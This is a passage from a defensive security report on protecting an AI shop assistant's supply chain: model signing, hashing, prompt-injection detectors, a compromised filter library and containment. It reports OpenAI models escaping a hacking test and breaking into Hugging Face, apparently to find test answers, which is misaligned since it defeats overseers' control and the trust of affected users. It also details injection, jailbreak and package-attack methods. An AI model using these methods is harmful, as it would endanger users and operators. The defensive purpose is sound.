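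The hashes cover exact bytes, so converting a model to another format leaves the new files without a valid signature, even if the weights are the same. If the shop converts a pickle file to safetensors, it should verify the publisher's signature first, then convert the file and sign the result itself. The original laboratory's signature also does not cover the many GGUF copies that volunteers make, so users of those copies have to trust the volunteer.

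A list of paths and hashes doesn't show whether a release is current, either. An attacker who controls a hub could replace a model's latest version with an older one that has a known fault but still carries a genuine signature. The shop can prevent this by pinning the hash of the release it approved. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add the model's version and training-data sources to the signed information.

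### Signing without a long-lived key

Traditional signing requires the publisher to protect a private key for years and replace it if someone steals it. Google argues that the average developer does not want to do this. Attackers exploited a long-lived secret when they stole LiteLLM's publishing token, and a stolen signing key would be just as useful for impersonating a model's publisher.

Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services, removes the need for a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how a training pipeline would use it. The process goes roughly as follows:

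1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives an identity token, a short message in which that company confirms who has logged in. An automated build system can get a token of its own.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio issues a certificate that connects the key to the signer's identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
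4. The program signs the manifest, after which nobody needs the private key again.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and the certificate, and returns proof that it has done so.

A verifier can check the signature years after the certificate has expired, because the time in the log entry shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid.

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record to which people can add entries but from which nobody should be able to remove or change them. It arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. With four entries, a, b, c and d, and a hash function h, the calculation is:

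- Left pair: L = h(h(a), h(b))
- Right pair: R = h(h(c), h(d))
- Root: h(L, R)

To prove that c is in the log, Rekor supplies h(d) and L. The verifier computes h(c), combines it with h(d) to get R, combines L with R, and compares the result with the published root. Such a proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below. If the log's operator altered an old entry, the root would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier root could prove that the log had been altered.

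If an attacker takes over the contractor's Google account, they can get a certificate and sign a malicious adapter in the contractor's name. The log does not prevent this, but it records a public entry that the contractor could notice. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. In October 2025, Sigstore was still developing a program to do this for them.

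The log does not guarantee that every user gets the same model, although Google says it does. A dishonest publisher could sign two different versions and send them to different customers. Both signatures would appear in the log, where someone might find them, but both customers' checks would pass.

The OpenSSF tool also supports ordinary keys and certificates, and uses the same kind of manifest and bundle for every signing method. The choice of method affects what the signer has to protect and what the verifier has to know.

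| | Ordinary key | Company certificate | Sigstore login |
|---|---|---|---|
| What connects the key to its owner | Whoever gave the verifier the public key | A certificate authority, often the company's own | Fulcio, relying on Google, GitHub or Microsoft |
| What the signer must protect | The private key, for as long as it is in use | The private key, for as long as it is in use | The login account or build system |
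| What the verifier must know | The correct public key | The authority's root certificate | The signer's identity and login provider |
| Public record of signatures | No | No | Yes |

An ordinary key suits two parties who already know each other. The contractor could hand the shop a public key when they sign their contract, and neither would depend on any outside service. The arrangement becomes awkward when a laboratory has a million users, who all need to find the right key and learn of any change to it.

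Sigstore's main drawback is that its log is public, so anyone can see who signed something and when. Companies that want to keep this private can run their own copy of the service. A company with its own certificate authority can also sign models for internal use without publishing anything. OpenSSF's example command for checking a certificate specifies only the authority's root certificate, not a particular signer, so a company would be wise to use an authority that issues certificates to very few people.

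### A manifest of three files

Suppose that the shop's contractor delivers the adapter in a folder of three files and signs it through Sigstore, logging in with Google as release@contractor.example. The manifest might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

| Path | Hash |
|---|---|
| adapter_config.json | 3fa1…08c2 |
| adapter_model.safetensors | 91d0…b47e |
| chat_template.jinja | b84c…e605 |

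The shop runs the verification command with the folder, the signature file, the contractor's address and the name of the login provider. The tool first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the three files again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. They all match, so the shop's pipeline accepts the adapter.

Now suppose an intruder edits the copy on the hub. The chat template includes the instruction "Staff must approve refunds above 50 euros", and the intruder changes the 5 to a 9. The file is the same length and differs by one byte, but its hash is now something like e27f…419a. The manifest's signature is still valid because nobody has changed the manifest, but the third hash in it no longer matches the file, so verification fails.

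The intruder could also edit the manifest, replacing b84c…e605 with the new hash so that the files match it. But the contractor signed the original manifest, and that signature is not valid for the edited one, so verification would fail at the first step.

The intruder's best option is to sign the altered folder from an account of their own, helper@mail.example. The new signature is valid, all three hashes match, and the transparency log contains a proper entry. A pipeline that checked only for a valid signature would accept the model. The shop's command requires a signature from release@contractor.example, so the tool rejects the intruder's.

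Whoever verifies a model must therefore name the signer they expect. Sigstore's library has a default way of signing models but not of verifying them, because no verification default would be sensible, according to its documentation. The login provider matters too, since the same account name may belong to different people on different services. A careless developer could still defeat the check with a script that takes the expected signer's name from the signature file itself, because the tool would then accept any signer.

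The shop also has to learn the right name from a source the intruder does not control, such as the contract for the adapter. The model's page on the hub is a poor source, because the people behind the fake Privacy Filter could easily have added a line to their copied model card telling users which signer to expect.

An intruder can also delete the signature file, which makes the model look like the many that nobody signed. The shop's pipeline should therefore treat a missing signature on the adapter the same as a bad one.

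### Files missing from the manifest

In one example, Red Hat signs IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, deletes its configuration file and runs the verification again. The tool reports a mismatch.

The opposite case, in which an attacker adds a file after signing, is at least as important. Some loading programs use optional files, such as a separate chat template, if they are present. An attacker might change how a model behaves by adding one, without altering any file the publisher signed.

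According to Sigstore's documentation for version 1.1.1, the tool makes a new manifest from the folder and reports a problem if it differs from the signed one. An added file would put an extra line in the new manifest, so verification should fail, although the documentation does not discuss this case directly. The shop can confirm it in a minute by adding an empty file to a signed folder and running the check. The tool ignores Git's version-control files, so the signature doesn't protect anything in those paths. A loading program would not normally read them, but a pipeline can delete them to be safe.

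The shop should also test the tool with a deliberately altered model. An unofficial copy of Sigstore's *Releases* page lists a fix in version 1.0.1 for a bug that made the command-line tool report success even after a signature check had failed. If this is right, a pipeline that used version 1.0 could have accepted altered models. The tool is also a Python package with eight direct dependencies, which the shop has to pin and scan like any others.

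### The time it takes to hash a large model

A verifier has to read every byte of a model to compute its hashes. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 GB. If a computer can hash 2 GB per second, the time is

140 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 70 seconds

Hashing adds little time if the shop does it once, when the model arrives. Downloading 140 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost 19 minutes, so hashing adds about 6%. The delay matters more if the shop checks the model each time a server starts, particularly if new servers have to start quickly when many customers arrive at once. Hashing several pieces of the files at the same time can shorten the delay, as long as the disk can supply the data fast enough. The OpenSSF tool can hash files in pieces.

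It is worth checking a model more than once, because someone could change it on the shop's own disk after it passes the first check. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. They argue that a system should ideally verify a model before every use, and they built Sentry to make this fast enough to be practical.

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. If each weight takes four bytes, the model is 6.4 GB and the slowest speed was about 0.25 GB per second. Hashing the 140 GB model at that speed would take more than nine minutes, so the assumed 2 GB per second is too high for some combinations of processor and hash function.

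Sentry hashes a model's weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. In common hash functions, each step needs the result of the one before. This makes them poorly suited to a GPU, which gets its speed from doing thousands of small calculations at once. Sentry instead cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks separately, and combines the results in a Merkle tree like Rekor's. GPT2-XL would give about 780,000 blocks.

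Programs tend to scatter a model's layers across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried copying the layers into one continuous block before hashing, which needs twice the memory, and hashing each layer separately, which also shows which layers have changed. Reading the layers in place was usually fastest, at 11 to 269 times the speed of a CPU. The largest gain came with GPT2-XL and the SHA-3 hash function, and would cut 26 seconds to a tenth of a second. The gains were much smaller for SHA-256, from 1.1 to 30 times across all the versions tried, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function.

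The comparison probably overstates Sentry's advantage somewhat. The CPU had 64 cores, but the baseline hashed the model sequentially, so a version that used more cores would have narrowed the gap. The tests also stopped at 1.6 billion weights, and a 140 GB model would not fit on the 48 GB GPU the researchers used.

Sentry also has a security advantage. An ordinary check reads the files from disk, and the application loads them afterwards, which gives an intruder a short time to swap them. Sentry hashes the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, so it checks the copy that will run. But its hash covers only the weights, so the shop would still have to check the chat template and configuration in the usual way, which takes almost no time because the files are small.

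### Who signs and who verifies

For years, almost nobody signed models. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic et al., 2023) found signed commits in 132 of the 63,182 Hugging Face repositories it examined, or 0.2%. Signing a commit, which is a recorded change to a repository, shows who made that change. But the next person can add an unsigned change, so a signed commit gives weaker assurance than a signature over the complete model.

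Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found that only 20.2% of the signatures that did exist on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 50.2% on PyPI and 68.5% on Maven, a registry for Java packages. A signature can fail for innocent reasons, such as when the key has expired or the signer never published it. On Docker Hub, which distributes container images and provides its own signing tools, every signature was sound.

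Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied what persuades people to sign. Nearly all Maven packages had signatures, because Maven requires them. News of major attacks and new security standards had no measurable effect on signing. Maintainers who had signed a package once usually kept signing. If model publishers behave the same way, a signing requirement from Hugging Face would increase adoption more than another major attack, and the Sigstore tools might help make the signatures valid.

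Model signing has made some progress since then. According to Sigstore, NVIDIA introduced it in July 2025 in NGC, its catalogue of models and software. Red Hat publishes its own build of the OpenSSF tool. That build is listed on PyPI as a technology preview, with version 1.0.1 dated 27 April 2026. In May 2026, the latest version of the original tool was 1.1.1, from October 2025. Its PyPI page still labelled it alpha software, although Google had called version 1.0 stable.

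These are companies that sell or distribute AI software, and several of them helped create the format. Independent publishers on Hugging Face have less reason to sign their models. In 2025, Google planned to build signing into the upload process of model hubs, which would remove most of the work. Sigstore also suggested that a framework such as PyTorch could sign a model automatically when a developer saves it.

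Verification seems to be even rarer, though there appears to be no public count. Hash checks were not among the recurring patterns in the loading code that Nguyen and colleagues studied, and people who don't compare hashes are unlikely to check signatures, which takes more work. The shop may therefore find that its contractor will sign an adapter on request, while the publisher of its open-weight model offers nothing to verify. In that case, the shop can hash the model when it approves it and sign the manifest with its own key. This would reveal any later change, but it could not show that the first download was genuine.

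### Whether a hub can vouch for its own files

Most people who download a model rely on the hub to deliver what the publisher uploaded. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how far a hub can justify that trust after an intrusion.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the intruder, a group of OpenAI's models, had escaped from a test of their hacking skills through a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores copies of software packages for an organisation's developers. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the models were looking for the answers to the test.

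The attackers got in through the system that processes datasets. They first used a malicious dataset configuration to make a server return its files, including passwords. A second attack used a Jinja template to run code on the server.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that its container images and software packages were clean. According to the fuller account of 27 July, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

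The finding is believable, partly because changing other people's models would not have helped the intruder find answers. But it depends on Hugging Face's reading of its own records, and the reconstruction covers only the actions the company could recover. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) noted at the time that no outside investigator had confirmed the results.

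According to noze, the intruder also gained administrator access to several of the company's internal server clusters and permission to change source code. Hugging Face reviewed its code and found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly warns that the absence of a malicious release does not mean the intruder was unable to make one.

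Comparing files with expected hashes is convincing only if the intruder could not have changed the expected hashes too. If a hub stores its models and their expected hashes on the same systems, an intruder may be able to change both. A user could independently check a model against a hash recorded before 9 July, or against a signature that the publisher made on its own computers.

Signing every model on the publisher's behalf would be convenient for a hub, and Sigstore suggests that hubs could do this for models that arrive unsigned. Some software registries use this arrangement, but Schorlemmer and colleagues explain that users then cannot detect a change that somebody made inside the registry before signing.

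A hub's signature could still reveal changes made later if an intruder could not get the signing key. The July break-in gives some reason to doubt this, because noze reports that the intruder found a key that Hugging Face used to sign its internal login tokens and used it to produce valid tokens. If a key for signing models had been stored in the same place, the intruder could have altered a model and signed it as Hugging Face. Keeping the key in a separate hardware device would make it harder to copy, though an intruder who controlled the signing service might still be able to have the device sign files. Sigstore's short-lived certificates would leave no stored key to steal, but an intruder who controlled the signing service could request a certificate in the service's name. The transparency log would then record each signature outside Hugging Face's systems.

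## The case for filtering at run time, and what a filter cannot see

Signatures, scans and component lists cover files that exist before the shop's assistant goes into service. The shop cannot scan a customer message or product review that nobody has written yet. If such text contains instructions meant to mislead the model, a runtime filter is the first control that can examine it.

A filter can also follow a conversation as it develops. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026) writes that attackers often begin by asking what an assistant can do, which tools it has and which requests it refuses. Each question seems harmless, but the answers help the attacker write a more precise attack. Meiri works for Akamai, which sells a runtime filter and announced a detector for this kind of probing in August 2026. His article gives no error rates for the detector.

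OWASP's advice to plan for a fooled model is a more general reason for controls at run time. The aim, in OWASP's 2026 wording as quoted by Invicti, is that "nothing important breaks". A filter helps by removing some misleading text and catching some of the bad answers that follow. But a filter can also miss an attack, so the advice is a stronger argument for limiting what the assistant can do, such as by setting a maximum refund, than for filtering.

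### Models the customer cannot inspect

Filters have their clearest advantage with the commercial model that answers the shop's hard questions. The shop doesn't have that model's files, so it cannot scan them or notice from a changed hash that the provider has replaced the model under the same name.

The shop could ask the model the same test questions every week and compare the answers. This might reveal a large change, but models often word the same answer differently, and a backdoor would stay hidden unless one of the questions contained its trigger. The shop is therefore left with the provider's assurances, a filter on the text it exchanges with the provider, and limits on the tools the model can use. Meiri points out that such a filter works with any provider's model and the customer can choose whether it records, changes or blocks suspicious text.

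The shop still needs build-time checks if it uses a hosted model, because it runs a library to connect to that model. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 attackers published a malicious version, 2.4.6, of the official Python library for Mistral AI's models. The public source repository had no release with that number, so comparing the package with its source would have exposed the malicious version.

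### Where a filter sits and how it decides

Suppose that a customer asks the shop's assistant to refund a lamp. A thorough filter would check text at four points:

1. The customer's message arrives. The filter looks for attempts to override the assistant's instructions, which security researchers call jailbreaks.
2. The assistant retrieves the order and the lamp's product page. The filter checks this text too, because an outsider may have planted instructions in it. This is indirect prompt injection.
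3. The model asks the refund tool to pay 40 euros. The filter checks that the order belongs to this customer and that the amount is within the limit.
4. The model writes its reply. The filter looks for abuse, other customers' details and anything else that doesn't belong in a support message.

Fixed rules suit the third check, since 40 is either within the limit or not. For free text, most filters use a classifier, a small model that gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1. The filter flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

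A filter checks only the text that a program gives it. In the documentation for Guardrails AI, an open-source filtering library, the developer imports the library, creates an object called a guard, and then calls its `validate` function on a piece of text. This order matters when one of the application's packages is malicious.

### How well current filters perform

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors of indirect prompt injection on text that tools return to a model. The tests used two simulated workplaces. AgentDojo covers office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled every output that had changed. In τ-bench, the attacks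 were in product names, which a dishonest seller on a marketplace could write.

The middle three columns below show the share of attacks each detector caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts. BIPIA is an older test of emails, tables and code. The last column shows how many AgentDojo tasks false alarms would have stopped at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms |
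|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

A team that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have had almost no protection in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts, but none of the attacks used in the test. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs with new ones, so training on an attack's wording did not help it detect that attack inside tool outputs. Horizon-Labs had trained on text similar in form to tool outputs. The shop should test a detector on outputs from its own order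 system before relying on a published score.

False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, and a task needs n of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

if the errors are independent. With f at 1% and four lookups, this is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, so roughly one harmless request in 25 would run into trouble. Some false alarms look absurd to a person. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's message confirming a new password.

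Catch rates will probably be lower in practice. Liu used fixed attacks and calls the results upper bounds, because an attacker who knows which detector is in use can rewrite the text until it passes. The thresholds also came from the same harmless outputs as the test, which favours the detectors. On BIPIA, nearly every detector missed most injections that asked for a harmless but unrelated task.

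In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors mainly on attacks from the live web. Their dataset has 38,675 pairs of web pages, and the pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection is one that Perplexity's browsing agent met on a real site between September 2025 and September 2026. They trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs and used the rest for testing.

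On HTML pages, BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, prompted to act as a detector, caught about 97% of attacks but flagged 14.3% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% of attacks and flagged 4.0% of clean pages. (The catch rates come from the paper's accuracy and false-alarm figures.) BrowseSafe-Guard cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, against at least $18.95 for the frontier models. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-alarm rate rose to 7.4% on pages converted to Markdown, a simpler text format.

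Perplexity's researchers helped build both the detector and the test, and the training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. PIGuard's results show how much this can inflate a detector's score. The collection also began with pages that Perplexity's existing classifier or its search patterns had flagged, so it contains few attacks that both would miss.

One result in the same paper is a good argument for a separate filter. Fifteen models carried out tasks on the attacked pages and, in a separate test, classified those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model identified it as an attack in the classification test. Evidently, a model can miss an attack while handling a customer's request that it would detect if that were its only task.

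Chen and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by persisting. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When an AI system rewrote the injection after each failure, for up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 95% against Kimi K2. These figures are for models rather than a filter, but they suggest that testing with fixed injections can greatly understate the danger.

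Filters for jailbreaks have similar trade-offs. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that checks both the prompt and the response. It caught 93.1% of attacks against ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, by checking the prompt alone, and 93.9% by checking both. The best competing filter caught 72.0%. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

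A good current filter can stop most known attacks that resemble its training data, with little overhead. It is designed to check text such as customers' messages and product pages, but a malicious package can do its damage without producing any text for the filter to check.

### A compromised package, step by step

Suppose an attacker takes over the shop's gateway library, and the shop's pipeline installs the new version without checking it. The table shows what happens from the package's installation to the first question.

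| Step | What the malicious package can do | State of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Run a build script, if it comes as source code. A ready-built wheel only unpacks. | Not running |
| Python starts | Run a line from a start-up file, as one version of LiteLLM did | Not running |
| Import | Run any statement at the top level of its files | At most loaded, with no text to check |
| Theft of credentials | Read the model provider's key and the database password from the process's environment | At most loaded, with no text to check |
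| Outbound connection | Send the keys to the attacker's server | At most loaded, with no text to check |
| First customer question | Copy the question or change the answer | Makes its first check |

The filter starts running only in the last row, when the attacker may already have the keys. It would still check the customer's question correctly, using a classifier as good as any in the tests above.

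### Three premises and their exceptions

The case against relying on a filter to stop malicious packages has three premises:

1. The malicious code runs before the filter checks anything.
2. The malicious code's network traffic does not pass through the filter.
3. The malicious code has the privileges to alter the filter.

If all three hold, a filter on prompts and answers cannot prevent the theft, and the shop needs a check before installation. But each has exceptions, and some matter in practice.

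Malicious code that acts during installation, start-up or import runs before the filter's first check. Importing the filter before the gateway would not help, because a loaded filter does nothing until the program sends it text. A filter already running as a separate service would also miss the code, because it receives no text from a package during installation.

A run-time filter has a better chance of catching malicious code that runs when a customer sends a request, such as a malicious chat template. The template runs on every request, after the filter has started, and its effects may appear in the answers. In the two trojan-carrying models found on Hugging Face in November 2026, the template made every answer begin with a command for the user to run. A support assistant does not need to send customers commands, so a simple rule on outputs could have blocked the first command.

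A check on the customer's message would have missed that template, because the template adds its text after the check, on the way to the model. Some harmful templates would also get past a check on the answer. If an intruder raised the refund limit in the template from 50 to 90 euros, the assistant would grant a refund of 80 euros, and its wording would look normal. A rule on the refund tool would catch this, provided the shop had stored the 50-euro limit outside the template. A check on the answer may also detect weights with a backdoor, but only when somebody uses the trigger.

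The premise about network traffic has fewer exceptions. When malicious code opens its own connection, the operating system sends the data to the network without involving the filter. A product like Akamai's works on the traffic between an application and its model, which does not include data sent to an attacker's server. A thief with the provider's key can also use the model from another computer, where the shop's filter does not apply.

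Stolen data would reach the filter if the malicious code hid it in the assistant's output. For example, the attacker could pose as a customer and send a request, and the code could add other customers' addresses to the reply. An attacker has little reason to do this when a direct connection works. If the shop blocks direct connections, the assistant's replies become one of the few ways to get data out, and the filter becomes more useful.

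Malicious code can alter a filter that runs in the same Python process, because Python lets code replace the functions of other libraries there. One line in the compromised gateway could replace `validate` with a function that approves everything, and the filter would still appear to work. According to Safety's *PyPI*, a vulnerability record, the malicious Guardrails AI release could act with the privileges of the process that installed or imported it.

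If the filter runs on a separate machine, under an account that the assistant cannot use, the malicious code cannot change it. The code could still skip the filter, or send it a harmless sentence and send something else to the model. The shop can prevent this by storing the provider's key only on the filter's machine, so that every request to the commercial model has to go through the filter. This also keeps the key out of reach of a compromised gateway.

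The premise about traffic is enough to show that a filter cannot catch keys being stolen at start-up. Even if the filter were already running and no attacker could alter it, it would never receive the stolen keys to check. The argument is much weaker for components that do harm through the model's text, where a filter may be the first control to raise an alarm.

### When the filter was the malicious package

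In May 2026 attackers compromised the Guardrails AI library itself. According to the maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), the attackers published version 0.10.1 on PyPI at about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

SafeDep obtained a copy from a PyPI mirror and compared it with version 0.10.0. The attackers had added 15 lines to the end of `__init__.py`, the file that Python runs when a program imports the package, and had changed nothing else. The added code did the following:

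1. It checked that the computer was running Linux, and did nothing otherwise.
2. It downloaded a file called transformers.pyz from git-tanstack.com. Both names imitate well-known software projects.
3. It saved the file in a temporary folder.
4. It ran the file with Python, without checking what it had received.

In the last step, a Python function started the attackers' program and waited for it to finish. An application that imported Guardrails AI therefore could not create a guard or validate any text until the attackers' program had ended or moved into the background. The attackers did not change the other files, so the filter probably worked normally afterwards.

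SafeDep could not recover transformers.pyz, so its exact behaviour is uncertain. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), a record of malicious packages, describes the release as stealing credentials, spreading to other packages and trying to remain on the machine. The record also lists servers that SafeDep found in the JavaScript part of the same campaign, so it may describe the campaign's malware as a whole. The maintainers reported no sign that data had left through their own systems, but keys stolen from users would have gone to the attackers' servers instead.

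The attackers got in with an employee's stolen GitHub token, according to the maintainers' account as relayed by Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*. They used it to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories, which exposed the passwords for publishing to PyPI. SafeDep had earlier written that the source of the credentials was unknown and that the attackers had not used the package's release workflow. Both accounts can be true if the attackers got the passwords from other workflows and then uploaded the package directly.

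Build-time controls had a reasonable chance of catching this release. The added lines were in plain text and downloaded a program and ran it, a combination many static rules check for. A sandbox would have recorded nothing if it only installed the package, or if it imported it on a Mac. Anyone who had pinned version 0.10.0 was safe.

Dependency scanning was slower. OSV's malicious-package record appeared at 05:49 UTC on 12 May, nearly five hours after the release, and the maintainers' advisory reached the database only on 19 May. The advisory lists installations made on 11 May as affected. But 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May was already 1 am UTC on 12 May, so a European company that searched its logs by date could wrongly conclude that it was safe. Searching for the version number avoids this mistake.

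The library has also had ordinary flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* reports that versions from 0.2.9 up to 0.5.10 ran any Python code that an attacker placed in an XML file. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) concerns Guardrails Hub, from which developers download extra checks for the library. Installing one ran a script named in its manifest without proper validation, so anyone able to publish on the hub could have run code on a user's machine. Adding a check to a filter is an installation, so it belongs in the build pipeline with the others.

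Many filters also depend on a classifier model. Liu started from the most downloaded prompt-injection detectors on Hugging Face, and a development team might well do the same. The team would then have another model to pin and scan, ideally one with a signature to verify.

### Containment

Runtime security often refers to both filters and containment. A filter allows or blocks something based on its content. Containment limits the files, credentials and network addresses that a process can reach, whatever the content, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It also applies from the moment a process starts, which closes the time gap that malicious packages exploit.

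A limit on outgoing connections would probably have stopped the Guardrails AI attack. The shop's assistant only needs to connect to the commercial model provider, the order database and the payment service, so its firewall can block everything else. The download of the attackers' program from git-tanstack.com would then have failed. Because the added code did not handle errors, the import would have failed too, and the assistant would have been out of service. Python's error report would have pointed to the line responsible.

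A list of forbidden addresses would have been much weaker, since the attackers had registered the domain only two days before. According to SafeDep, their JavaScript malware was even harder to block by address because it sent stolen credentials through Session, an encrypted messaging network with no fixed server, and also uploaded them to a GitHub repository. A list of permitted addresses would block both routes on the shop's production server, which needs neither service. Build pipelines usually need GitHub, so the shop would need further measures there, such as fetching source code from an internal copy and blocking direct access to GitHub.

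Scoped credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. The key for the refund tool could allow at most 50 euros per refund and 1,000 euros a day. If the shop took three days to notice the theft, the attacker could pay out at most 3,000 euros. The assistant's database account could have access to orders but not card details, and its key for the commercial model could have a monthly spending limit.

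The same idea applies to package publishers. If the stolen token at Guardrails AI had worked for only one repository, or if publishing had required a second person's approval, the attackers would have had a harder time reaching PyPI. Short-lived credentials also help. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes attackers who altered the workflows of many projects to send stored publishing tokens to outside servers. They obtained some tokens but apparently never used them on PyPI, and PyPI invalidated them. Short-lived tokens would have expired on their own.

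A process can sometimes obtain credentials that nobody gave it. On Amazon's cloud, a program can often get temporary credentials for its machine by requesting them from a fixed internal address, and SafeDep found that the JavaScript malware tried this. The shop should block the assistant's access to that address or make sure the machine's credentials allow very little.

Sandboxed loading means opening an untrusted component in a process that has no network access, no passwords and only the files it needs. It works for the filter as well as for pickle files. A filtering library only needs to receive text and return a verdict, so the shop could run it in a separate container without the provider's key or the database password. Version 0.10.1 would have had access to little there except the messages it was checking. Some filters need a key to send text to an outside model. For those, the shop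 should create a key with a low spending limit and allow only that connection.

This kind of separation takes work, and it can slow the assistant down or break it when a legitimate service changes its address. Malicious code in the gateway could still read customers' questions and change the answers, because the gateway has to handle both. Any permitted connection could also carry stolen data out. For example, the code could send the data to the commercial provider using the attacker's own account, and the firewall would allow the connection because the address is approved.

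Containment also tells the shop little about what it has installed. A month without blocked connections could mean that a package is clean, but a malicious package could also be waiting for a certain date, or have detected the firewall and made no connections. A blocked connection is better evidence that something is wrong, although it may not identify the package responsible, and a harmless but badly configured library can also cause one.

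The maintainers advised treating any machine that had installed version 0.10.1 as possibly compromised and replacing every credential it could reach. Scoped credentials would have shortened the list of replacements. To find out in May which machines the advice applied to, the shop would have needed a lockfile or an SBOM for each one, including the developers' laptops and the build servers.

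## Whether a valid signature shows that software is safe

A signature identifies a file's signer and reveals later changes, but it does not show how the signer made the file. A provenance attestation adds a signed statement of the source code, build system and build steps that produced the file. In May and October 2026, attackers used genuine build pipelines to publish malicious releases, and at least some of these releases had valid attestations or signatures.

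### What provenance adds to a signature

Suppose that the maintainers of examplepkg, the small package deep in the shop's dependency graph, publish version 2.3.4 with provenance. The attestation might contain these invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| File | examplepkg-2.3.4.whl, hash 7c1e…20af |
| Source | github.com/example/examplepkg, commit 5d0b…91e3 |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted build machines |
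| Workflow | release.yml, started by a change to the main branch |

The commit's hash identifies one exact state of the source code. A workflow is a file that lists the steps of an automated build. The build system signs the attestation, usually through Sigstore, with a certificate issued to the workflow instead of a person. The shop can then check that its copy of the package matches the package hash in the attestation and that the source repository named there is the real one.

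The value of an attestation depends on who could write it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a standard from OpenSSF, defines three build levels.

| Level | Requirement | Attack it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The release has provenance, which may be unsigned | None, because an attacker can write a false record. It does catch honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong branch |
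| 2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the provenance | Replacing the file or editing its record after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets away from the project's build steps | Tampering with one build from another, and forging provenance from inside a build |

Level 3 matters most to projects that build their releases on the same service where they run strangers' code, for example to test a proposed change. All three levels concern only the build, so if somebody adds malware to the source code, a Level 3 build will include it in the package and give the package a valid attestation.

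### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token like the one that attackers stole from LiteLLM in March 2026. On PyPI it works as follows:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token naming the repository and workflow.
3. The workflow sends the token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the maintainer's settings.
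4. PyPI returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.

An attacker who searches the project's stored secrets will no longer find a publishing token. But any code that runs inside the permitted workflow can follow the same steps as a legitimate release and publish anything.

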